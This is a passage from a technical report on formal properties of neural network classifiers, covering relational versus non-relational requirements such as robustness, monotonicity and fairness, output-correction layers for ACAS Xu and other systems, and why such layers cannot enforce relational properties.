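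With several classes, it also matters which number has to be monotone. Suppose a rise in income lifts the score for "accept" from 1 to 2 and the score for "refuse" from 0 to 3. The "accept" score has risen as required, but the applicant is now refused. A bank that cares about decisions should require that the "accept" score minus the "refuse" score never fall as income grows, or state the rule in terms of predictions.

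Some requirements resemble monotonicity although no single feature increases. Christakis and colleagues required that if a classifier of handwritten digits reads a blurred image correctly, it also read the sharp original correctly. Blurring may change almost every pixel. The network they tested violated this rule. Every constant classifier satisfies the rule, since it gives both images the same label, so the rule is relational. Although the rule mentions the correct label, one run is not enough to establish a violation, because misreading the sharp image violates the rule only if the classifier reads the blurred one correctly.

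**Individual fairness** is the idea that similar people should get similar treatment. Boetius and Leue formalise a simple case, dependency fairness, in which people who differ only in a sensitive attribute must get the same class. This property needs an arity of only two, even though they write it with one input for each of the attribute's A possible values, because if the A predictions are not all equal, some two of them differ. Boetius and Leue find the criterion too simple. A network that never receives the attribute satisfies it automatically, but its decisions can still be unfair in practice, since other features can stand in for the attribute.

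### One perturbation applied to many inputs

An attacker who wants a classifier to fail on a whole stream of images may not be able to tailor a disturbance to each one. The universal adversarial perturbations mentioned in the previous section avoid the need, because one pattern serves for many inputs. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, study the absence of such patterns. For two photographs x₁ and x₂ with correct labels c₁ and c₂, the requirement is that at least one of them keep its label:

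for every pattern p with ‖p‖∞ ≤ ε: F(x₁ + p) = c₁ or F(x₂ + p) = c₂

Here ‖p‖∞ is the largest change that the pattern makes to any pixel.

The constant-classifier test gives no result for this rule. If the photographs show a cat and a dog, a classifier that always predicts "cat" complies, because the cat photograph keeps its label under every pattern, but one that always predicts "car" does not.

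The recombination test shows that the rule is relational. The classifiers "always cat" and "always dog" both comply with it. But a classifier that copies "always dog" near the cat photograph and "always cat" near the dog photograph breaks the rule, because it is wrong about both photographs even without perturbation.

The word "or" makes the requirement relational. If both photographs had to keep their labels under every pattern, the requirement would split into one non-relational rule for each photograph. With "or", checking the photographs separately can fail to show whether the classifier complies. Banerjee and Singh describe a case in which each photograph has a pattern that fools the classifier, but no single pattern fools it on both. The classifier complies, but a verifier that treats the photographs separately finds each one vulnerable and cannot prove compliance.

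Many requirements lie between "all" and "at least one". Banerjee and Singh also consider a reader of binary digits whose faulty camera distorts every image in the same way, and ask for the most digits it can misread. If the requirement allows at most t misread digits, t + 1 wrong answers under one distortion prove a violation, so the arity is t + 1. When t = 0, the arity is 1, as in the "and" version of the photograph rule.

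### Local robustness

A property's arity is the number of classifier runs it involves whose outputs are not yet known. An output that engineers have already recorded is fixed data, like a distance or a speed limit. Some familiar requirements can therefore be either relational or non-relational, depending on which outputs have been recorded when the guarantee is made. Local robustness is the best-known example.

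Written out for a reference input x₀, its two readings are:

- own label: if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, then F(x) = F(x₀)
- fixed label: if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, then F(x) = c, where c is a label chosen in advance

Both Katz and colleagues and Fukuda and colleagues define the property by the own-label formula. But in their introduction, Fukuda and colleagues describe it as a demand for correct predictions near a clean input, which is the fixed-label version with c as the true class. The two versions can give different results when the classifier is wrong at x₀. For example, a network that classifies a stop sign and every slight variation of it as a speed limit sign satisfies the own-label formula but violates the fixed-label version.

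As the previous section found, the own-label rule, unlike the fixed-label rule, is relational. Retraining can also make a classifier break the fixed-label rule while it still satisfies the own-label rule. With a reference distance of 2.5 km and a radius of 0.3 km, the toy classifier predicts "go on" everywhere from 2.2 to 2.8 km, so it satisfies both the own-label rule and the rule with the fixed label "go on". Suppose engineers retrain it and the switch from "turn" to "go on" moves from 2 km to 3 km. The new version predicts "turn" throughout the interval, so it still satisfies the own-label rule but breaks the fixed-label rule at every distance in the interval.

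For someone checking a finished network, the choice of formula hardly matters, because a single run at x₀ gives a label that will not change. Katz and colleagues checked five reference points of one ACAS Xu network in this way. At one of these points, they proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. At three others, they proved robustness for δ = 0.1. They therefore recommend setting the acceptable radius separately for each point.

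The choice does matter for someone who modifies the network. Leino and colleagues added a correction layer to a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide, to enforce 500 local robustness rules. They took the label for each rule from the original network, before adding the layer, so the layer had a fixed label to enforce around each of the 500 points. Under the own-label reading, the layer would have to enforce whatever the network predicts at the reference point x₀, which can change with every round of training. The layer would then need the result of a separate run at x₀ before it could check the output at x.

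### Old and new versions

Companies often require that an update not change existing answers, meaning F_new(x) = F_old(x) for every x. This requirement is non-relational even though it involves two runs, because the old version is fixed. S(x) is the set of score vectors whose top class is F_old(x), and any recombination of compliant new versions also complies.

A requirement that compares a new model with a fixed old one remains non-relational even if it links different inputs. Suppose a bank promises that the new model will not refuse anyone the old model accepted if their income has since risen. The new model must then accept an application x if the old model accepts any otherwise identical application with a lower income. Working out S(x), the set of outputs allowed at x, may take a long search through the old model's answers, but it doesn't require a second run of the new model.

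If engineers are still changing both models, neither model's outputs can serve as a fixed record. One can then treat the pair as a single system that takes one input and returns both sets of scores. Agreement is a requirement on that combined output, so it is a non-relational property of the pair. Banerjee and Singh nevertheless group the comparison of two networks on the same input with relational verification. Their grouping reflects the work of verification, which involves analysing two networks under either classification.

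For ACAS Xu, the lookup table serves as a fixed old version. Katz and colleagues found a counterexample to rule 8, an input on which the network was inconsistent with the table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and they wrote that retraining would address it. But an improved version is seldom meant to agree with the old one everywhere, so a practical rule would cover only the inputs on which the old answer was right.

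### Advice over time

A pilot who has just received the advisory "strong left" should not receive "strong right" a second later. Whether this requirement is relational depends on the classifier's inputs and on what counts as one execution.

Suppose first that an execution is one call of the classifier, and the classifier sees only the current positions and speeds. The rule then applies to pairs of calls. Whenever input x₂ can follow input x₁ one second later, the classifier must not predict "strong left" for x₁ and "strong right" for x₂. Every constant classifier complies, so the rule is relational.

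ACAS Xu, however, takes the previous advisory as an input. If we call that advisory a, the rule becomes "if a is 'strong left', then F(x, a) is not 'strong right'". This rule is non-relational because it concerns only one call. Rules 8 and 9 already have this form. Rule 9 requires a reversal from "weak right" to "strong left" when an intruder is close on the right, so a general ban on reversals would contradict it. The non-relational version relies on the surrounding software to supply the right value of a. If a correction layer changes an advisory, the software must pass the corrected advisory to the next call. Otherwise, the rule will prevent reversals of an advisory the pilot never received.

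One can instead count a whole encounter as one execution, like a trace in Clarkson and Schneider's theory. The record of a single encounter then shows any reversal, so the rule is non-relational whatever the classifier takes as input. Some requirements remain relational even when each execution is a whole run. For example, checking the spacecraft rule of Christakis and colleagues, where each game is one execution, still requires comparing different games.

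### Group fairness and recourse

Individual fairness compares people one pair at a time, while group fairness compares rates. A common version limits the gap between the acceptance rates of two groups:

|Pr(F(x) = accept | group A) − Pr(F(x) = accept | group B)| ≤ 0.05

A classifier that accepts everybody meets the requirement, and so does one that refuses everybody. Using the first for group A and the second for group B produces the largest possible gap in acceptance rates, so the requirement is not non-relational. If the applicants come from a continuous distribution, it is also not a k-safety property for any k, for the same reason as the 1 per cent limit on errors in the previous section.

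For a finite population, the requirement becomes a k-safety property, but with a large k. If each group has 500 applicants, the limit of 5 percentage points permits a difference of 25 acceptances, so a violation means a difference of at least 26. To prove a violation in favour of group A, an auditor has to show acceptances in A and refusals in B. After a acceptances and r refusals, the true difference is at least a − (500 − r), which reaches 26 only when a + r is at least 526. The requirement is therefore a 526-safety property. An auditor who has seen only 525 decisions can have strong evidence of unfairness but cannot prove it.

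Recourse is the requirement that every refused applicant have some feasible route to acceptance:

for every x with F(x) = refuse, there is an x′ in R(x) with F(x′) = accept

R(x) is the set of applications that the person could realistically submit instead. As described in the previous section, this requirement is outside k-safety when R(x) is infinite. If each person has at most m alternatives, refusals of the original application and all its alternatives, at most m + 1 in total, prove a violation.

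The finite version is still relational. Suppose an applicant can choose between a three-year and a five-year loan and can change nothing else. One model accepts only the three-year application and another accepts only the five-year one. Each model lets the applicant get a loan, but a third model that copies the refusal from each would reject both applications. A bank could avoid the problem with a stricter rule, such as accepting every three-year application from people with a steady income. That rule is non-relational, but it secures recourse only for people who can meet its conditions.

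### Requirements in official texts

Laws and regulators' guidance seldom contain formulas, so someone has to choose one before a requirement can be classified as relational or non-relational. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many that assess borrowers or job applicants, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which is too general to classify. The article also calls, where appropriate, for measures against inputs designed to make a model commit a mistake. A model can only make a mistake if there is a right answer. When the right answer is on record, as with a labelled photograph of a stop sign, the natural formula is local robustness with a fixed label, which is non-relational. A loan application may have no agreed right answer, and the closest precise requirement is then a relational one, that small changes to the application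 have small effects.

The same article requires a system's instructions to declare its level of accuracy. As with the error limits in the previous section, a declared error rate over all future cases is not a k-safety property, but a declared result on a fixed test set is.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper gives guidance on what the agency calls Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning applications. The agency asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable, meaning that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. Over the whole range of operating conditions, this is global robustness and therefore relational. The agency also asks for a monitor that checks whether inputs and outputs stay within specified limits, which is a non-relational check. Such a monitor cannot detect instability, because nearly identical inputs can produce very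 different outputs that are both within the limits.

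## Guaranteeing a non-relational property by correcting the output

A monitor that checks each output against fixed limits can raise an alarm and also replace any output that breaks a rule with a permitted one before anything acts on it. If the rule is non-relational, this correction guarantees compliance for any classifier, however large or badly trained.

### The pointwise argument

A non-relational property requires f(x) to lie in the allowed set S(x) for every input x. Let c be any procedure that takes x and f(x) and returns a member of S(x). A correction layer turns f into a new classifier g:

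g(x) = f(x) if f(x) ∈ S(x), and g(x) = c(x, f(x)) otherwise

In both cases g(x) lies in S(x), so g has the property. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, size or training, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof. They only need to run the network and read its output.

The argument requires that S(x) contain at least one vector for every x, and that the layer be able to decide whether f(x) belongs to S(x) and find a member if it does not. If S(x) is empty at some input, no classifier has the property. Computation can also be an obstacle. For the ACAS Xu rules, a few comparisons of distances, angles and speeds determine S(x), but the bank's promise about applicants whose income has risen may require a long search for every application.

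In designing a correction layer, preserving what the network has learned is harder than satisfying the property. A layer that always returned "turn" would satisfy the toy classifier's proximity rule, but it would ignore the network.

### Self-correcting networks

The correction layer that Leino and colleagues built handles rules about the ranking of the classes, which they call safe-ordering constraints. Each rule has a precondition P, which can be any test on the input that a program can carry out, and a postcondition Q, which combines comparisons between scores with "and" and "or". Writing yᵢ for the score of class i, with "clear of conflict" as class 0, the postcondition of the head-on rule is:

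y₀ < y₁ or y₀ < y₂ or y₀ < y₃ or y₀ < y₄

The method assumes that no two scores are equal, so the opposite of y₀ < y₁ is y₁ < y₀, and the rules do not need a "not".

Given an input x and the network's scores y, the layer works as follows:

1. It tests every precondition on x and joins the postconditions of the rules that apply with "and". This gives the active postcondition. If y satisfies it, the layer returns y unchanged.
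2. Otherwise, it rewrites the active postcondition as a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of comparisons that must all hold, and satisfying any one alternative is enough.
3. It moves to the front of the list the alternatives under which the network's top class can stay on top.
4. It takes the alternatives in turn and draws each as a graph, with one node per class and an arrow from the class that must score higher to the class that must score lower. If the arrows form a cycle, no ranking satisfies the alternative, and the layer tries the next.
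5. For the first alternative without a cycle, it arranges the classes in an order that follows every arrow. Computer scientists call this a topological sort. The network's top class goes first if no arrow points to it.
6. It hands out the network's original scores in that order, the highest score to the first class and so on.

If every alternative contains a cycle, the layer abstains, which means that it returns a special symbol instead of scores.

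The cycle check is correct because the active rules can all be satisfied exactly when their graph has no cycle. Suppose the rules require A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A. Any two of these rules are compatible, but all three together would require A to beat itself. If the graph has no cycle, at least one class has no arrow pointing to it. Placing that class first, removing it from the graph and repeating the process produces a valid ranking. The layer can reassign the old scores to match this ranking because the rules concern only the order of the scores.

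Leino and colleagues illustrate the correction with the ACAS Xu rule that "clear of conflict" must not come last when the intruder is far away and slow. The network returns [100, 900, 300, 140, 500], so "clear of conflict" does come last. The rule offers four alternatives, one for each advisory that "clear of conflict" could beat. Beating weak left would remove the network's first choice from the top, so that alternative goes to the end of the list. The example uses the alternative in which "clear of conflict" beats weak right. The graph then has a single arrow, and one order that follows it is weak left, strong right, clear of conflict, weak right, strong left. Handing out 900, 500, 300, 140 and 100 in that order gives [300, 900, 140, 100, 500]:

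| Class | Advisory | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| 1 | Weak left | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | Weak right | 300 | 140 |
| 3 | Strong left | 140 | 100 |
| 4 | Strong right | 500 | 500 |

Swapping the two lowest scores, 100 and 140, would be a smaller correction that also satisfies the rule, since it changes two scores instead of three. Several orders can follow the same arrow, and the sorting algorithm in the paper's appendix would return [140, 900, 100, 300, 500] here. All these results keep weak left on top.

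### Transparency and accuracy

Leino and colleagues use "transparency" to mean keeping the top class where possible. They prove that if at least one allowed score vector at x has the same top class as f(x), the corrected network predicts that class. This holds because a class can come first under an alternative exactly when no arrow points to it. Step 3 tries the alternatives with no arrow to the original top class before any others, and step 5 then puts that class first. The theorem does not guarantee that the other classes keep their ranking.

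A second theorem guarantees that the corrected network classifies an input correctly whenever the original network does, provided that at every input some allowed score vector ranks the correct class first. When the original is correct, its top class is the correct class, so some allowed vector ranks that class first and transparency preserves the prediction.

The assumption is about the rules, not the network. If a rule forbids the correct class at some input, the layer changes a correct output there to a wrong one. Rules and reference answers can differ, as the ACAS Xu rules that fail on the lookup tables show. This does not always threaten accuracy, because a table can violate the example rule by ranking "clear of conflict" last and still have a best advisory that the rule permits. But if a rule requires a top advisory different from the table's, the layer changes an output that matches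 the table.

When the network is wrong, correcting its output may or may not help. Suppose the network ranks "clear of conflict" first in a head-on encounter. If no other rule applies, the sorting algorithm promotes the turn that the network scored highest. Ruling out one of two classes would leave the other, but here four turns remain, and the highest-scoring one may be in the worse direction.

### Results and running time

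Leino and colleagues compared their layer with ART, a 2020 method that retrains the network. ART adds a term to the training objective that measures how badly the network breaks the rules. If this term reaches zero, the network is safe, but training may never reduce it to zero.

| Test | Original | ART | Correction layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe networks, out of 36 unsafe ACAS Xu networks | 0 | 36 | 36 |
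| Mean accuracy of those networks | 100% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Rules guaranteed, out of 500 for vehicle collisions | 328 | 481 | 500 |
| Accuracy on vehicle collisions | 99.9% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

The 100 per cent scores for ACAS Xu measure agreement with the original networks, not with the lookup tables. The original training data are not public, so the test used 5,000 random points for each network, labelled with that network's own predictions. The original networks therefore score 100 per cent by definition, and the corrected ones do so because the layer did not change the top advisory at any test point.

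The labels also put ART at a disadvantage, because a retrained network is scored as wrong wherever it differs from the original, even if the new advisory is better. ART scored only 94.3 per cent even on the nine networks that were already safe. The experiment shows that correction changes a network's output less than retraining does, but not which method gives better advice. It also cannot show how good the advice is where the layer changes the top advisory, because none of the random points fell in such places.

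The vehicle-collision task has only two classes, so a correction swaps their order. No test point needed correction, so the accuracy did not change. After correction, the image classifier from the previous section satisfied the superclass rule on every input. It lost no accuracy because the layer could leave the top-ranked class in place and move the other four members of its superclass up behind it.

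The layer added from 0.26 milliseconds per input for ACAS Xu to 0.82 milliseconds for ResNet-50, an image network with about 24 million parameters. It added 0.77 milliseconds for an image network with about 1 million parameters, so network size hardly mattered. These delays are small, but the layer made the smaller image network's predictions take about 12 times as long. For 30 intruders, the added delay for ACAS Xu totals about 8 milliseconds, well within the one second it has. However, the measurements come from a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and avionics hardware could be much slower.

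The worst case is also much slower than the average. Finding an order that satisfies an arbitrary combination of comparisons is NP-complete. Each combination of alternatives is quick to check, but rules that apply together can produce many combinations. Ten rules with four alternatives each produce 4¹⁰, or about a million. The layer generates them one at a time and stops at the first that works. In experiments with randomly generated rules, adding rules or alternatives had little effect on the running time, while adding classes increased it. These experiments are weak evidence about the worst case, because rules that almost conflict could still force a long search. Engineers who need a strict time limit would have to examine their own rules before deployment.

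At the same time, they should look for rules that conflict. Suppose one rule requires class 1 to win when x ≤ 0.5 and another requires class 0 to win when x ≥ 0.5. Both apply at x = 0.5, so the layer abstains there. The formal definition counts abstention as compliance, but an unmanned aircraft still needs an advisory. Leino and colleagues reject a simple alarm for ACAS Xu because the system cannot stop in mid-flight. Checking for conflicts requires only the rules, not the network, and Leino and colleagues report that the ACAS Xu rules leave at least one permitted ranking at every input.

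### Rules about the scores themselves

Reordering cannot enforce the one ACAS Xu rule that limits the value of a score, but other constraint layers can enforce such limits. Researchers have developed them mainly for control and optimisation, where the outputs are quantities such as speeds or forces, but the pointwise argument is the same. Many of these layers use projection, which replaces a forbidden output with the nearest allowed one.

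Projection and swapping give different scores when they correct a violation of a ranking rule. Suppose the toy classifier scores "go on" at 3 and "turn" at 1 on an input where "turn" must win. A swap changes the scores to 1 and 3. Projection moves them to the nearest point where "turn" scores at least as high as "go on", which is a tie at 2 and 2. To make "turn" win, engineers have to require that it lead by some margin. With a margin of 0.2, projection gives 1.9 and 2.1.

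*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a layer that enforces any number of linear inequalities, A(x)y ≤ b(x), whose coefficients and limits may depend on the input. If the raw output breaks an inequality, the layer treats each subset of the inequalities as a set of equations and moves the raw output to a point that solves them, which gives one candidate per subset. When the equations have more than one solution, a second trained network helps to choose the point. The layer then discards every candidate that breaks any of the original inequalities and returns the remaining one closest to the raw output. If the allowed set is non-empty, at least one candidate survives, because some subset of the equations describes a corner, edge or face that lies wholly inside the allowed set. The returned output therefore satisfies every inequality in exact arithmetic.

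The drawback of this approach is that the number of subsets can reach 2ᵐ − 1 for m inequalities. Five outputs and 11 inequalities give 1,023 subsets. Once the superclass is fixed, the image classifier's superclass rule involves 475 comparisons, which is far too many for this approach, although sorting handles them in under a millisecond.

In one experiment, networks learned to solve optimisation problems with five outputs. CAffNet had no measured violations on 1,000 test problems, while an earlier layer, HardNet, violated 1.8 per cent of the inequalities and almost all of the equalities. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose problems with more constraints than HardNet can guarantee, so its failures were expected. CAffNet took about 1.3 seconds for the whole test set, HardNet less than 2 milliseconds and a conventional solver about 26 seconds.

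*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles convex sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. It describes the allowed set as the overlap of two simpler sets and alternates between steps towards each. The process converges to the nearest allowed point, but a real program has to stop early. Its output then satisfies every equality, up to rounding, but the other constraints only approximately. The largest benchmark problems had 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints. In the vast majority of test problems, no constraint was violated by more than 0.001 and the solution was within 5 per cent of the best value. On the smaller problems, which had 100 variables, a graphics card needed 6.5 milliseconds for one problem and 13.5 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024.

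Curved constraints need another approach. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) replaces each constraint with a straight-line approximation at the current output, takes a cautious step towards satisfying it, and repeats. The paper proves that the violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, provided that the constraints are smooth enough and that the output cannot get stuck where no small step reduces the violation. For example, if the only constraint is to stay outside an elliptical obstacle, an output at the exact centre of the ellipse gets stuck, because the approximation is flat there and the step has length zero.

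They tested the layer on a vehicle that had to plan ten moves around such an obstacle, with 50 variables, 80 constraints and 500 correction steps per plan. On average over 100 starting positions, the quantity being minimised was 1.4 per cent higher in the layer's plans than in the best solution, against 13.6 per cent for an older method, DC3. Neither method satisfied every constraint. The layer's largest error in the equations of motion was 0.058, while DC3 satisfied those equations exactly. The largest violation of the obstacle constraint was 0.006 for the layer and 0.066 for DC3.

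Ordinary projection can also make training harder because it sends many different raw outputs to the same point on the boundary. A small change in the raw output may then leave the final output unchanged, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust the weights. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) avoids this problem for a fixed convex set. Its layer pulls every raw output towards a chosen point inside the set, by an amount that depends on the output's distance from that point, so that different raw outputs always give different results strictly inside the set. However, the layer also moves almost every output that was already allowed, which a transparent correction would leave unchanged.

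| Layer | Constraints | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues | Order of the scores, with "and" and "or" | Exact, or abstention if the rules conflict |
| Zhao and colleagues | Linear inequalities that may depend on the input | Exact, apart from rounding |
| Grontas and colleagues | Convex sets that may depend on the input | Equalities exact apart from rounding, the rest to a tolerance |
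| Goertzen and colleagues | Smooth curved equalities and inequalities | To a tolerance, under conditions |
| Schneider and Kuhn | One fixed convex set | Exact, apart from rounding |

Rounding matters less for the sorting layer because that layer only reorders existing numbers. If the scores are distinct, arithmetic error cannot change the resulting order. The projection layers compute new numbers, so a result that should lie exactly on a boundary may end up slightly outside it. For ranking rules, a margin larger than the expected error prevents this. For iterative methods, a final check can catch any output that is still outside the limits, but the system then needs a safe fallback.

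Projection is also harder when a property contains the word "or". In the head-on rule, the score vectors [2, 3, 0, 0, 0] and [2, 0, 3, 0, 0] are both acceptable because a turn has the highest score in each. Their midpoint, [2, 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0], gives "clear of conflict" the highest score. The allowed set is therefore not convex, and neither CAffNet nor Πnet can handle it as a single set. Engineers could project onto each of the four alternatives and keep the nearest result, but this takes four projections instead of one.

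### Preconditions that need perception

All these layers have to determine which rule applies. An ACAS Xu layer can compare the measured distance with 1,500 feet, but no one knows how to write the condition in "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake" as a formula on the pixels of a camera image. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) discusses the same problem for stop signs. A formula would have to cover every position, shape and orientation of a sign, and anyone who had one could use it as the detector instead of machine learning.

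They propose using a second neural network, which they call a specification network, as part of the rule. If d is a network trained only to detect stop signs, the rule becomes:

if d(x) = "yes", then F(x) = "decelerate"

They use such rules for verification, but the pointwise argument also applies to them. With d fixed, the rule is non-relational and its precondition is computable, so a correction layer can run d on each image and put "decelerate" first whenever d outputs "yes". However, the guarantee only concerns what d detects, which may differ from what is on the road. If d misses a sign, the layer does nothing, and if d reports a sign that isn't there, the car brakes for no reason.

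The detector can still make the car safer. Suppose the driving network fails to brake for 2 per cent of stop signs and the detector misses 1 per cent. The corrected system fails only when both networks fail on the same sign. If their errors are independent, that happens for 0.02 per cent of signs. If the driving network fails on every sign that the detector misses, it happens for 1 per cent. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the specification network on different data and preferably giving it a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators could supply such networks as a common reference.

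The experiments were small. The traffic-sign images had 16 by 16 pixels and covered ten kinds of sign, and the networks had only a few dozen hidden units. For each kind of sign, the verifier proved that whenever the specification network recognised it, the classifier classified the image the same way. For handwritten digits, the verifier found violations in every classifier on which it finished. A specification network that never outputs "yes" makes the rule true of every classifier, so the specification network has to be tested separately on images with known contents.

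### Compliant but wrong

The accuracy theorem guarantees only that correction preserves right answers, so a network with random weights would still be useless after correction. Zhao and colleagues also warn that their guarantee covers only the constraints engineers have written down. Those constraints may be incomplete or based on an inaccurate model of the physical system.

One of their experiments shows that a system can obey its constraints and still fail at its task. A simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. It arrived near the goal without a collision when they trained the network together with the correction layer, but got stuck near an obstacle and never arrived when they added the layer after training. Leino and colleagues found no clear advantage in training with their layer attached. A likely reason is that their tests judged each prediction separately,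 whereas each corrected command to a robot changes its position when it chooses the next one.

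## Why correcting the output cannot enforce a relational property

The correction layers in the previous section all enforce rules that judge one answer at a time. The toy classifier's consistency rule compares answers at two distances, and no similar layer can enforce it while leaving unchanged the classifiers that already satisfy it. The same holds for every other relational property.

### The impossibility argument

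A correction layer is a function w that takes an input x and the network's scores at x, and returns scores. It turns the classifier f into g:

g(x) = w(x, f(x))

Suppose that engineers want the layer to meet three conditions:

- It receives nothing except x and f(x).
- The corrected classifier g has the required property, whatever f is.
- If f already has the property, g is identical to f.

**If every constant classifier has a property and some other classifier does not, no layer meets all three conditions.**

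For the proof, let x be any input and v any score vector. The classifier that returns v for every input has the property, so by the third condition the layer must leave it unchanged. The layer must therefore return v whenever it receives x and v. Since x and v were arbitrary, the layer always returns the scores it receives. A classifier that violates the property therefore still violates it after correction, which contradicts the second condition. This proof is original to this report.

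Suppose a bank's model accepts an applicant with an income of 20,000 and refuses an otherwise identical applicant with an income of 30,000. The layer receives one application at a time, along with the model's decision. For the second applicant, it receives exactly what it would receive from a model that refuses everybody. The layer must not change that model's decisions, because no applicant is refused for earning more. For the first applicant, it receives what it would receive from a model that accepts everybody, whose decisions it must also leave unchanged. The layer therefore has no basis for correcting either decision.

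Constant classifiers are robust, monotone and fair in the senses defined earlier, so the proof covers all three properties. The proof puts no limit on how complicated w may be, so a large trained network used as w would fail too.

A similar proof covers relational properties that some constant classifiers violate, such as the left-right reflection rule for ACAS Xu. By the recombination test, every relational property has a violating classifier h whose answer at each input matches that of some compliant classifier at that input. The layer must leave all those answers unchanged, so h still violates the property. For non-relational properties, the previous section's layer, which changes only forbidden outputs, meets all three conditions. So if at least one classifier complies with a property, a layer of this kind can enforce it exactly when the property is non-relational.

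The third condition could protect only the predicted class, as the transparency of Leino and colleagues does. The proof then shows that the layer never changes a prediction, so it still cannot enforce a relational rule about predictions. It can enforce some rules about scores, but in a useless way. Take global robustness in its score form, where inputs within δ of each other must get scores within ε. Let M be the largest absolute score in y, and let the layer return

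w(x, y) = ε · y / (2(1 + M))

Every new score lies between −ε/2 and ε/2, so any two outputs differ by less than ε and the property holds for every network. But the ranking of the classes does not change, so the predicted class still changes at the same inputs. A value of ε therefore means little unless the typical size of the scores is also known.

### What security research found about monitors

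Computer security researchers had found a similar limit much earlier. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor has information about the execution in progress but not about the executions that could have happened instead. Schneider showed that it can enforce a policy only if whether an execution satisfies the policy depends on that execution alone. This excludes restrictions on information flow, such as non-interference. He adds that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one, instead of stopping the program, makes no material difference.

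Schneider notes that his result does not cover mechanisms that analyse a program's text, as compilers and theorem-provers do, or mechanisms that rewrite the program before it runs. The counterpart for a classifier is to stop requiring that the layer work for any f. Engineers can analyse how a network behaves around x and build what they learn into the correction, but they have to repeat the analysis after every round of training. Alternatively, they can restrict the network's design so that every f that training can produce has the property.

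Other ways to enforce a relational property still treat the network as a black box. The correction layer can store earlier outputs, run the network on other inputs, or alter classifiers that already satisfy the property.

### Remembering earlier answers

Schneider's monitors have memory within a single execution. For example, one of his policies forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. If a classifier's whole stream of answers counts as a single execution, a layer with memory can compare each new answer with the earlier ones.

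For a bound on how fast a score may change, this works well. Suppose the score may change by at most K per kilometre, and the layer has already returned the scores s₁, …, sₙ at the distances x₁, …, xₙ. At a new distance x, the score must lie

- no lower than the largest of the values sᵢ − K|x − xᵢ|
- no higher than the smallest of the values sᵢ + K|x − xᵢ|

The layer moves the network's score to the nearest point in this range. The triangle inequality guarantees that the range is not empty as long as the earlier answers satisfy the bound pairwise. If the network satisfies the bound everywhere, the layer never changes its scores.

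The drawback is that the layer's outputs depend on the order of its inputs. Suppose the network's score is 0 at 1.9 km and 1 at 2.0 km, and K is 1. If 1.9 km comes first, the layer returns 0 there and 0.1 at 2.0 km. If 2.0 km comes first, it returns 1 there and 0.9 at 1.9 km. Two aircraft with the same network but different histories would get different scores in the same situation.

Rules about predictions are harder to enforce, because answers that satisfy the rule can leave the layer with no valid answer later. Suppose the layer has answered "turn" at 1.5 km and "go on" at 2.5 km. These answers satisfy the consistency rule because the distances are far more than 100 metres apart. If the layer is then queried in steps of 100 metres from 1.5 km towards 2.5 km, each answer must repeat the previous one, so it must answer "turn" at every step up to 2.4 km. But at 2.4 km the rule also requires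 "go on", because of the answer at 2.5 km. To be sure of avoiding such conflicts, the layer would have had to answer "turn" at 2.5 km and at every other distance.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) calls a history a losing prefix if no strategy for choosing future answers can still guarantee the property. An enforcer controls the answers but not the inputs, so it has to allow for every possible continuation. It must step in just before a prefix becomes losing, which may be long before any visible violation. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) had already refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

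Coenen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general which policies are enforceable when runs arrive one after another without a known limit on their number. Their result concerns systems whose runs go on indefinitely and policies written in a rich formal language, so it does not apply directly to a classifier that gives one answer per run. When a fixed number of runs proceed in parallel, they can compute an enforcement strategy in advance, but this takes a lot of computation. They tested a program that shares a resource between two processes, with the rule that swapping the processes' roles must swap the outcome. Computing the strategy took 313 seconds for pairs of runs and did not finish within two hours for more than two runs. Once the strategy was computed, enforcing the rule over 10,000 steps took about 0.15 seconds.

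A more modest use of memory is to raise an alarm without changing the answer. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that store every past decision of a classifier. For each new decision, the monitor returns all earlier ones with a similar input and a dissimilar output, which a human expert can examine. The simplest version compares each new input with every stored one, number by number. With a million stored inputs of 150,500 numbers each, this takes about 150 billion comparisons for each new input.

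Search trees speed up the search when inputs have few dimensions. With n stored inputs of d numbers each, search time grows roughly as n^(1 − 1/d). For a million stored inputs, this is 10,000 if d is 3 but about 500,000 if d is 20. Even so, the monitors took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision for networks with over 350 million parameters, because the size of the network does not affect the search.

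A clean record in such a monitor does not show how the classifier treats inputs it has not yet received. Gupta and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a weakness that never appears in practice may be acceptable. That is reasonable for ordinary loan applications, but much less so when an attacker chooses the inputs. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained to be robust triggered fewer alarms, but still a considerable number.

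### Running the network at other inputs

Extra runs of the network give a layer the outputs for both sides of a comparison, and sometimes one extra run is enough. Suppose a loan decision must not depend on a sensitive attribute with two possible values. The layer runs the network once with each value and returns the average of the two score vectors, so the result is the same whichever value the applicant has. If the network already predicts the same class for both values, that class has the highest score in both vectors and therefore the highest average, so the prediction does not change. With A possible values, the layer needs A runs.

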